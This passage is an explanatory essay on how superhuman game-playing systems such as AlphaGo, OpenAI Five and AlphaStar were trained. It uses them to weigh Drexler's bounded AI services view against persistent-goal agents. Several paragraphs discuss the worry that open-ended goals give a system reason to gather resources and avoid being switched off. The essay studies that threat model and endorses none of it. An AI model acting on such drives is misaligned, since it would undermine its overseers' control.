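# What superhuman game-playing AI shows about competition without persistent goals

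## What is the disagreement, and which game-playing systems bear on it?

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence since the field began, because games have fixed rules, clear results and human experts to compare against. Since 2016, programs have beaten or matched leading players at Go, poker, Stratego and several video games. These results bear on a dispute about what form very capable AI will take. Some writers expect autonomous agents that pursue their own aims over long periods, while others expect a large collection of systems that each do a limited task when asked. Competition is a hard test of the idea that limited tasks are enough, because an opponent is trying to make the task fail.

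The best-known case is AlphaGo, a Go program from the London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. Lee lost the first three, won the fourth, and resigned the fifth after 280 moves. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes that last game as close until the very end. Lee had a week to learn how the program played and adapt. DeepMind had a stake in the series and had promised the million-dollar prize to charity, but AlphaGo's objective covered only the game on the board and didn't refer to a series, a prize or a next game.

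A system without persistent goals beat a champion who was adapting to it. The disagreement is about how much follows from that result, and for which contests.

### How such systems learn and play

An *episode* is one run of a task, after which the situation resets. For AlphaGo, an episode is a game of Go. During an episode, the program follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In most of the systems discussed here, the policy depends at least partly on a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training.

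*Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher *reward*, a number that the developers attach to outcomes. If a game lasts $T$ moves and $r_t$ is the reward after move $t$, training looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,],$$

the average total reward when the system plays by $\pi$. In the simplest arrangement every term is zero except the last, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Some developers add smaller rewards along the way to speed up learning. Either way the sum stops at $T$. A move that lost today's game but somehow made tomorrow's easier would count simply as a bad move.

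Google DeepMind says AlphaGo's developers first showed it thousands of games played by human experts, then had it play thousands more against different versions of itself. The second method is called *self-play*, in which a system trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Some later programs train without any human games.

Many of these systems also *search* during play, examining possible continuations before choosing a move. Ataraxos, a program for the board wargame Stratego, does this even though part of the position is hidden. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. A second network, trained to guess the opponent's concealed pieces, generates several plausible arrangements of them. The program plays out its candidate moves under each arrangement and estimates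 how good the resulting positions are. It then uses those estimates to adjust its policy for the current move only, and picks a move.

Most of the games here are *zero-sum*, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Two players in such a game have no reason to bargain, and a system can treat everything its opponent does as an attempt to beat it. With more players, alliances can matter even when the total to be won is fixed.

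### The AI services model

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the fullest statement of the view that advanced AI need not consist of general agents. It starts from the particular things people want AI to do, with examples ranging from driving a car and proving a theorem to "disarming an opponent". Each of these is a service, a task that a system completes with limited time and resources. No single service requires every ability. A society with general needs requires a way to produce new services on demand, and producing them is itself a set of tasks that AI can increasingly perform. In this view, generality is a property of the whole process of research, development and deployment, and no individual system has to be general.

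Drexler concludes from this that a self-modifying general agent would offer "no compelling value", because a suite of services could do anything the agent could, with components that people can test and replace separately. He also writes that military and economic competition do not in themselves require agents with open-ended, self-directed abilities. If he is right, a government or company that declined to build such agents would give up little.

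A widely discussed worry about advanced AI is that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler replies that this holds for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation program whose task ends with the current sentence would waste effort by acquiring resources for the future, however intelligent it was.

Drexler accepts that AI will sometimes act by itself. He counts self-driving cars as both agents and services. In an earlier talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) called AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero "superintelligent in the narrow domain of Go", and he deliberately chose a difficult example, military tactics. He said that systems directing a battle at machine speed would often be agents, but agents "pursuing bounded tasks with bounded goals", while people kept the strategic choices. He also grants that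 there is no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and he expects somebody to build dangerous agents unless others prevent it. The dispute is over whether open-ended agents offer enough of an advantage that anyone needs them to keep up.

Critics doubted this. In *Comments on CAIS* (Drexler's "comprehensive AI services"), Richard Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He thought many complex tasks do not split into separable parts. Something would have to coordinate the services, and that coordinator would probably need very long episodes to carry out and monitor its plans, making it less meaningfully "bounded". He also expected firms to remove people once they no longer improved on the machine's advice, and perhaps to give the combined system an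 unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value.

Scott Alexander's 2019 *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, was more sympathetic but undecided. Alexander noted that some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to train on. He also wondered whether a system that trained itself in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo did in simulated games, might acquire agent-like drives. He thought that if services are less effective than agents, there will eventually be pressure to build agents. Readers of his draft pointed him to an older essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which argues that tools tend to turn into agents for this reason.

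None of these arguments is specifically about opponents, but they are stronger when there is one. The demands of translation change slowly, so a developer can specify the task, test the system and leave it running. But an enemy or a business rival looks for whatever the system handles badly and does more of it. The advantage would then probably go to a system that keeps its aim, notices when its usual methods are failing and finds others without waiting for its developers to update it. Of the objections to Drexler, this is the one that game-playing systems can best test, because they faced opponents who looked for their weak points, and their objectives lasted only until the end of each game.

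### Skill, objectives and persistent goals

Much of the argument goes wrong by running together three things that can come apart.

*Skill against an opponent* means how often a system wins, against whom, and whether it keeps winning once its opponents have studied it. Skill alone is weak evidence of motives, and a person with a lifelong ambition to be world champion can still play badly.

A *game-bounded objective* is one defined only over what happens within a single game, like the sum written out above. A system with such an objective may still have to plan far ahead, because a game of Go can run to hundreds of moves and a good move may not help until a hundred moves later. An objective with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that the goal of playing the best possible chess could be served by converting all accessible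 resources into chess-playing machinery. That goal has no natural stopping point. AlphaGo's objective is bounded because the game ends and AlphaGo's only available actions are legal moves.

A *persistent goal* is an aim that a system carries from one task or episode to the next and that guides what it does in each. Ngo's imagined corporate system, told to maximise shareholder value, would have one. It might accept a loss this quarter to weaken a competitor next year, and it would have some reason to avoid being switched off in between. Having a persistent goal differs from having *open-ended agency*, the capacity and disposition to choose one's own tasks and means in the world. The corporate system's goal persists even though the system did not choose it.

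A system can keep knowledge from one game to the next without keeping a goal, and this is probably the most common source of confusion. AlphaGo played each game using what it had learned from a vast number of training games, but its objective covered only one game at a time. If anything was aiming to win the series in Seoul, it was the DeepMind team. Drexler makes the related point that in reinforcement learning, the training process and the system it produces are different things with different functions.

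Developers can verify that the training objective they wrote is game-bounded, but they cannot learn from this what goals, if any, the trained network has. Accounts of goal-directedness differ on whether such a system has goals.

### How strong the systems were

Most of the evidence comes from six systems. DeepMind built AlphaGo and also AlphaStar, which played the strategy video game StarCraft II. OpenAI built OpenAI Five, which controlled a team of five characters in the video game Dota 2. Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, played poker. Cicero, from Facebook's parent company Meta, played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances. Ataraxos is the most recent of the six.

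| System | Game | Hidden information | Players | What counted as success | Strength shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | No | 2 | Winning the game | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 (2016); a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 (2017) |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | Yes | Two teams of 5 | Destroying the enemy base | Beat the reigning world champions, team OG, 2–0 (2019), with a reduced choice of characters |
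| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Yes | 2 | Winning the match | Reached Grandmaster, above 99.8% of ranked players (2019) |
| Pluribus | No-limit Texas hold'em poker | Yes | 6 | Chips won per hand | Won against groups of professionals over 10,000 hands (2019) |
| Cicero | Diplomacy | Open board, but private talks and simultaneous orders | 7 | Territory held at the end | Top 10% of those who played more than one game in an online league (2022) |
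| Ataraxos | Stratego | Yes | 2 | Capturing the flag | Beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws (2025) |

Strictly speaking, a system is superhuman if it consistently beats the best human players over enough games that luck is a poor explanation. By that standard, the word is too generous for some of these systems, though people often apply it to all of them. Short matches leave room for doubt. If two players were equally good and each game were a coin toss, a given player would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, and would win both games of a two-game match 25% of the time. The case for AlphaGo is strong because it beat both Lee and Ke Jie. OpenAI Five's two wins against OG are weaker evidence by themselves.

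Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer is a better test of adaptation than AlphaGo's matches, and Sokota and colleagues designed it to be one. They spread 20 games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could prepare between them, told him that the program would not adapt to his play, and paid him extra for every win or draw. A three-time world champion judged the arrangement a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer still won only once. If the games had been independent, a program no better than he was would have had a probability below 0.00026 of achieving such a lopsided result. Sokota and colleagues concede that the games were not independent, because he was adapting.

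A superhuman program can still lose games to humans. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, winning 74% and 64% of the games. The first match's 256 games leave little doubt that the program was the stronger player.

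Pluribus can reasonably be called superhuman, although its opponents, a strong group of professionals, may not have included the best player alive. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players, but the top professionals are in the remaining 0.2%. Cicero finished in the top tenth of an online Diplomacy league, which is further from the best. Both systems competed well against skilled people who were free to adapt, which is relevant evidence, but neither result shows a system consistently beating the best players. This matters most for Cicero, because Diplomacy is the only game of the six in which players win by talking others into helping them. For contests of that kind, the evidence shows only that a system can compete well with good human players.

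## How did AlphaGo and its successors learn to win?

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a look-ahead search method that Go programs had used for about ten years. One network proposes moves and the other estimates who is winning. DeepMind followed it with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, each needing less human help than the last. All four share a basic design, which is easiest to see in AlphaGo.

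### The networks and the search

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. That allows roughly $10^{360}$ sequences of play, far too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the search. The program can consider only plausible moves, and it can stop before the end of the game and estimate who would win from there.

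DeepMind trained a *policy network* to find plausible moves, using about 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs had played on an internet Go server. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every legal move, and training raised the probability of the move the human had chosen. In games it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. So far, the network had been trained only to imitate human moves, and nothing in the training rewarded winning.

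DeepMind then copied the imitation network and trained the copy through self-play, against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy was rewarded only for the final result, so training favoured moves from won games over those from lost ones. Varying the opponent kept it from specialising against a single version of itself. After training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network.

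The second network, the *value network*, predicts who would win from a given position if the self-play network played both sides. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same final result. Its error on new games was 0.37, about twice its error on the games it had trained on. DeepMind then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained the network on one position from each, which brought the error down to about 0.23 on both training positions and new ones.

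*Monte Carlo tree search* puts the networks to work during a game. It builds a tree with the current position at its root and possible moves as its branches, and it grows the tree by running many simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The program starts at the root and follows the move with the highest score at each position, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. The policy network gives each legal move in that position a prior probability, $P$, which reflects how promising the move looks before any further search.
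3. The program estimates who is winning there. AlphaGo averaged the value network's answer with the result of a quick game that a much faster and cruder policy played out to the end.
4. The program updates the average result of every move on the path that led there, and adds one to each move's visit count.

The score in the first step decides where the search spends its effort. For a move $a$ it is

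$$Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\text{total visits}}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, $N(a)$ is how many there have been, and the total counts visits to all the moves available in that position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second favours moves that the policy network likes and the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate.

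Suppose $c = 1$. Move A has an average result of 0.5, a prior of 0.2 and 10 visits. Move B has an average of 0.4, a prior of 0.6 and 2 visits. Ignoring other legal moves, the total is 12 visits, whose square root is about 3.46. A scores $0.5 + 0.2 \times 3.46/11$, or about 0.56, and B scores $0.4 + 0.6 \times 3.46/3$, or about 1.09. The search explores B next, even though A has a better average so far. If B's average stayed at 0.4, the search would keep choosing B until it had 15 visits, when A would score higher, 0.591 to 0.588.

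When its search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most often, because a rarely visited move can have a high average value by luck. The imitation network gave the search better priors than the self-play network did, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of good moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

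### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, and won all five formal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games they also played, which allowed much less time per player, so the program was already stronger than he was but he could still beat it.

In the five months before the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind enlarged both networks and trained them for longer. It also trained the value network on games played by the full program, including search, whereas the earlier version had learned from games between policy networks playing without search. This version, called AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee 4–1.

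Lee's one win came in game four. His 78th move, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones, surprised the commentators. Google DeepMind gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Uberdude suggested in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a Go forum thread, that this number came from the policy network. If so, the selection rule helps to explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move. With $c = 1$ and a prior of 1 in 10,000, the bonus for an untried move reaches 0.1 only after the search has visited the position a million times. Until then, the search would hardly explore the wedge when AlphaGo was choosing its earlier moves.

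The low prior can't be the whole explanation, because the search can find a good move despite one. AlphaGo's celebrated move 37 in game two had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, according to Google DeepMind. A low prior probably matters more for an opponent's reply several moves deep in the tree than for the program's own next move, since every simulation passes through the root and only a fraction reach any particular position further down.

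A second fault appeared after the wedge was on the board. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who wrote that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79 and did not realise it until move 87. He explained that "realise" referred only to the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. AlphaGo no longer needed to predict the wedge, because it was searching from a position that contained it, but for eight moves its value network still rated a losing position as good. The search let AlphaGo respond to a surprise, but the response depended on networks that had learned from other games.

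### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned without human games. It began with random weights, played against itself, and trained on the results of its own search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues merged AlphaGo's policy and value networks into one. They also dropped its quick games played out to the end and its hand-designed descriptions of the board. The new network's only inputs were the current position of the stones, their positions over the last few moves, and whose turn it was.

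For each position in a self-play game, the network outputs a set of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a predicted result $v$. The search then runs 1,600 simulations and produces its own probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often it visited each move. When the game ends, the position also receives the actual result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

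$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is 0.64, while a prediction of 0.9 would have given a penalty of 0.01. The second term penalises the network for giving a low probability to the moves the search visited most. If the search put all its visits on one move, the penalty is about 2.3 when the network had given that move a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 when it had given 0.5. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength.

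This works because the search usually picks better moves than the network would by itself. Training brings the network's choices closer to the search's, and the improved network then makes the next round of searching better. To keep the process from slipping backwards, DeepMind had each new version play 400 games against the best one so far. The new version replaced the old one as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of those 400.

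Both targets in the loss, $z$ and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, come from a single game, so no term gives credit for what happens in another.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee in Seoul. After 72 hours DeepMind matched the two under the time limits used in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It used 4 of Google's specialised neural-network chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days, which beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had first learned from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

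AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, and it learned things in a different order from people. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later came to prefer some that were new to professionals. But it was slow to understand ladders, long chains of captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

DeepMind still supplied some knowledge of Go. The search used the rules to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move and score finished games. The developers also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, which gave them eight training positions for every one played.

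### AlphaZero and the argument over Stockfish

AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) do not have those symmetries. It also predicted an average result instead of a chance of winning, since both games can end in a draw. DeepMind otherwise used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method can be both general and strong. Although the method was general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

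Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a free program that had won the leading computer chess championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the settings to resemble tournament conditions, but chess programmers objected to several of them. Each program had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had tuned it to use less time on easy moves and more on hard ones. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which is little for a program running 64 threads.

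Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind ran a larger test for the final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on the same number of processor cores as in the championship. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won by large margins against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves.

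These results resolve most of the complaints, though AlphaZero's score fell from 64% in the first match to about 57% in the second, counting a draw as half a win. The hardware is harder to compare, because AlphaZero ran on specialised chips that Stockfish could not use. But AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so faster hardware is unlikely to be the main reason it won. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and used its network to pick the ones worth examining.

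### MuZero

AlphaZero's search still needed ordinary code, containing the rules of the game, to work out the resulting board after each simulated move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced that code with a model that the program learns.

MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns the current board, or the current screen of a video game, into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move and produces a new list, along with a prediction of any immediate reward. The third takes a list and gives move probabilities and a predicted result, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search can then look many moves ahead without working out an actual position. The lists need not resemble a board, because training requires only that the predictions made from them, up to five moves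 ahead, match the rewards, results and search probabilities from the real games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also set a new record for average performance on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. In Go, its learned model still worked well when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no further gain. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate there, which would limit the benefit of looking further ahead.

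MuZero did without the rules only in its search, though people often say it learned these games without knowing the rules. During training, the real game still provided the legal moves in the current position, applied the moves MuZero chose, and determined who had won. MuZero could also play as many games as it needed, and no loss put it at a disadvantage in later games. Its developers say the method does not directly handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

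### Where the adaptation happens

AlphaGo's weights did not change while it played Lee. Its procedure for choosing a move contains no training step, and DeepMind could later bring back the exact version that had won in Seoul to play AlphaGo Zero. The search tree did change during a game. After each of Lee's moves, the program made the new position the root, kept the part of the tree below it, discarded the rest and ran more simulations. It could therefore answer a plan that nobody had tried, provided its networks judged the resulting positions well. It had no separate model of Lee, because the same networks supplied the moves for both sides in its simulations.

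Lee carried what he had learned from one game into the next. The players would normally have drawn for colours in game five, but after his win Lee asked to play Black. DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, a commentary on the games, explains that he had already won as White, even though White was AlphaGo's preferred colour. That choice makes sense only to someone who thinks of the match as a whole. AlphaGo's networks were the same in game five as in game four, so if Lee had managed to recreate the position after his wedge, the program would probably have misjudged it again.

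This kind of forgetting does little harm in Go, because both players can see the entire board and, apart from a rule against repeating positions, the best move against perfect play depends only on the current position. Knowing an opponent's habits might help a player win faster or set a trap, but a program that evaluates positions well enough can do without it. Forgetting does more harm in games that hide part of the position, because what an opponent did several minutes ago may be the only clue to what they are doing now.

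## What did Dota 2 and StarCraft II require beyond board games?

In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, play continues while a player thinks, and each side sees only the parts of the map near its own forces. Both games also involve far more decisions than Go.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that a typical game lasts 45 minutes and that OpenAI Five chose about 20,000 actions per hero in that time, each from thousands of options.

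StarCraft II usually has two players, who gather resources, build bases and command up to hundreds of units at once. A player loses when all their buildings are gone. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. A game lasts roughly ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

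AlphaGo could answer a surprising move by searching from the new position. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not search during a game. Their networks turned observations directly into actions, so any foresight had to come from training.

### Memory within a game

Both systems used a *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, which keeps a list of numbers and updates it after every observation. If an enemy army walks out of sight, the list can still hold information about where it was heading. AlphaStar's policy takes as input everything it has observed and done since the start of the current game, and nothing from earlier games.

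OpenAI Five ran a separate copy of the same network for each of its five heroes, and each copy had its own memory. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see, so the copies received almost identical observations, but each chose its own hero's actions.

OpenAI investigated what the memory contained by training small extra networks to predict from it whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against the world champions, OG, these predictions rose for two heroes as they attacked a tower, then fell back to zero when OG's heroes chased them away. The memory held information about what a hero was likely to do over the next couple of minutes, and that information changed when the opponents responded. This is adaptation to an opponent, though it lasts only as long as the game.

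### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI trained the network with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The system plays with its current policy and compares the outcome with what the network had predicted. This difference is the *advantage*, $A$. Training makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse.

A few lucky games could push the policy a long way in a bad direction, so PPO limits each update. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO looks for weights that give a high average value of

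$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If an action had a probability of 10% and turned out well, raising it above 12% brings no further benefit in that update.

Training could proceed before a game finished. The machines running the games sent off about 30 seconds of play at a time, and training used the network's own prediction of future reward in place of the rest of the game.

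A reward for winning gives little guidance by itself, because most of the 20,000 decisions in a won game have little to do with the win. OpenAI therefore also rewarded things that players generally consider good, a practice called *reward shaping*. Winning was worth 5 and destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6. A hero lost 1 for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. Heroes grow much more powerful during a game and earn these rewards faster, so OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A barracks destroyed after half an hour was worth about 1.3.

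OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, which it says kept the two sides from finding situations that benefited both (OpenAI, 2018). Without this, two copies of the system playing each other might have learned to leave each other alone and collect gold.

Teammates created a further problem, since a hero may need to give up gold or its life for the team. OpenAI handled this with a setting called *team spirit*, $\tau$. If a hero's own reward is $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

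$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. With $\tau = 0.3$, the first hero receives 0.76 and each of the others receives 0.06. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI began training with a low $\tau$, which made it easier for each copy to learn which of its own actions had helped, and later raised $\tau$ to 1.

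Shaping made learning faster, though in a small test, a version rewarded only for winning or losing still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. The shaped reward was also an imperfect substitute for winning. OpenAI found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the original. The modified network earned almost the same shaped reward, which Berner and colleagues think is why training had not produced the improvement.

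### How far ahead the training looked

OpenAI Five's objective gave less weight to rewards that were further away. It multiplied a reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The weight falls to one half after $n$ steps, where $\gamma^n = 0.5$, so the half-life is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}$$

steps. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the system acted on every fourth frame, so a step lasted 0.133 seconds. With $\gamma = 0.998$, the half-life is $-0.6931 / -0.002002$, or about 346 steps, which is 46 seconds. OpenAI raised the discount factor as the system improved:

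| Stage of training | Discount factor | Half-life in steps | Half-life in game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the June 2018 version's training | 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds |
| Later in that version's training | 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5.1 minutes |
| Final setting, 2019 | about 0.99984 | about 4,370 | 9.7 minutes |

The last row comes from the *horizon* that Berner and colleagues report, which is the step length divided by $1-\gamma$. Their final horizon was 840 seconds, and the half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon.

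The first game against OG lasted 38 minutes. With the final discount factor, a win that far away had about 6% of the weight of an immediate one. With the original discount factor, its weight would have been practically zero, and only the shaped rewards could have guided the opening.

Looking further ahead helped the system win. When OpenAI continued training a skilled version that had a three-minute horizon, using longer horizons, its win rate rose, but the gains shrank towards the longest horizon tested, 12 minutes. The longest horizons may not have been necessary, because a new version that OpenAI later trained from scratch with a horizon of at most six minutes won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

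AlphaStar's main reward depended only on the final result. Its developers did not discount that reward, so an eventual win counted fully from the first second of the game. As with AlphaGo, nothing after the end of the game counted.

### The match against OG

OpenAI used existing methods at a much larger scale, although many researchers, including its own, had expected games this long to require new methods, such as systems that set themselves intermediate goals. Training the system up to the OG match took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. OpenAI (2019) estimates that the system played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months.

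In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost both of its public games against professionals at The International, Dota 2's main tournament. OpenAI kept training it, and by April 2019 had used eight times as much computation. In the months between, the system won all ten private games that Berner and colleagues list against three professional teams. It then beat OG, the world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. Twelve wins in a row are better evidence of its skill than the OG match alone, although OpenAI was still changing the system between matches and none of the other teams were world champions.

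Before each game the teams took turns choosing heroes from a pool that OpenAI had limited to 17. Here the system did use a kind of search. OpenAI had computed the network's predicted chance of winning for every possible pair of teams, and a program picked the hero with the best predicted chance against OG's strongest replies. After OG's first choice in game one, the predicted chance rose from 53% to 65%, so part of the system's predicted advantage existed before play began.

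About five minutes into the game, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the predicted chance of OpenAI Five winning dropped. At around 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, and the prediction reached 95%. The second game lasted less than 21 minutes.

### Why self-play can go in circles

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions. OpenAI included the older versions to prevent what it calls strategy collapse, in which a system learns to beat its latest opponent but loses the ability to beat others.

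DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the danger of self-play. A player that favours rock trains against itself and learns to play paper. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. AlphaGo Zero accepted a new version only if it beat the current best. That test would not catch this cycle, because every new version beats the one before it.

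StarCraft II has many cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors, because each kind of army is strong against some armies and weak against others. One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the system trains against all its past versions equally. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of versions approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each option a third of the time.

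DeepMind found this too slow for StarCraft II, since a system wastes many games on old versions that it almost always beats. It developed a *prioritised* form that chooses difficult opponents more often. If $x$ is the learner's chance of beating a given opponent, the probability of choosing that opponent is proportional to

$$f(x) = (1-x)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ focuses more strongly on the hardest opponents. Suppose $p = 2$ and the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays about 71% of these games against the opponent that usually beats it and about 1% against the one it usually beats.

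Vinyals and colleagues compared the methods in a smaller experiment. Plain self-play achieved a rating of 1,519 against a set of test opponents, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and prioritised play. But against the past version that beat it most often, the plain self-play system won only 46% of games on average, compared with 71% for the mixture. A system can therefore perform well on average while losing to strategies it used to beat.

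### AlphaStar's start from human games

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Random exploration would have had little chance of finding many of the game's strategies. For example, a system that has learned to fight with ground troops will usually do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Reinforcement learning then steers it away from aircraft before it can learn how effective they are.

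The imitation network alone ranked above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from the imitation network's choices. In some games, DeepMind also gave AlphaStar extra rewards for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) taken from a human game.

In the smaller experiment, reinforcement learning without human data reached a rating of 149, far below the 603 of StarCraft II's built-in "elite" computer opponent. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the human build orders raised it to 1,540. AlphaStar still depended on human examples, which AlphaGo Zero had made unnecessary in Go two years earlier.

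### The league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a *league*, a population of networks that play one another. It regularly saved frozen copies of the learners, and by the end of the 44 days of training it had created almost 900 of these. Three kinds of learner took part:

- **Main agents** learn to beat everyone. There was one for each of the three races, the different armies that a StarCraft II player can choose. They played about 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against all the frozen copies, with harder opponents more likely. The other 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and against past main exploiters.
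- **Main exploiters** learn to beat the current main agents. If one is losing too often to learn much, it practises against earlier main agents. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, DeepMind's system saves a copy and resets it to the imitation network, so that it can look for a different weakness.
- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat the entire league. After saving a copy, the system resets them a quarter of the time.

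An exploiter only has to beat its target, so it can rely on a single surprise attack that most opponents would stop easily. The main agent then faces that attack repeatedly until it learns to stop it.

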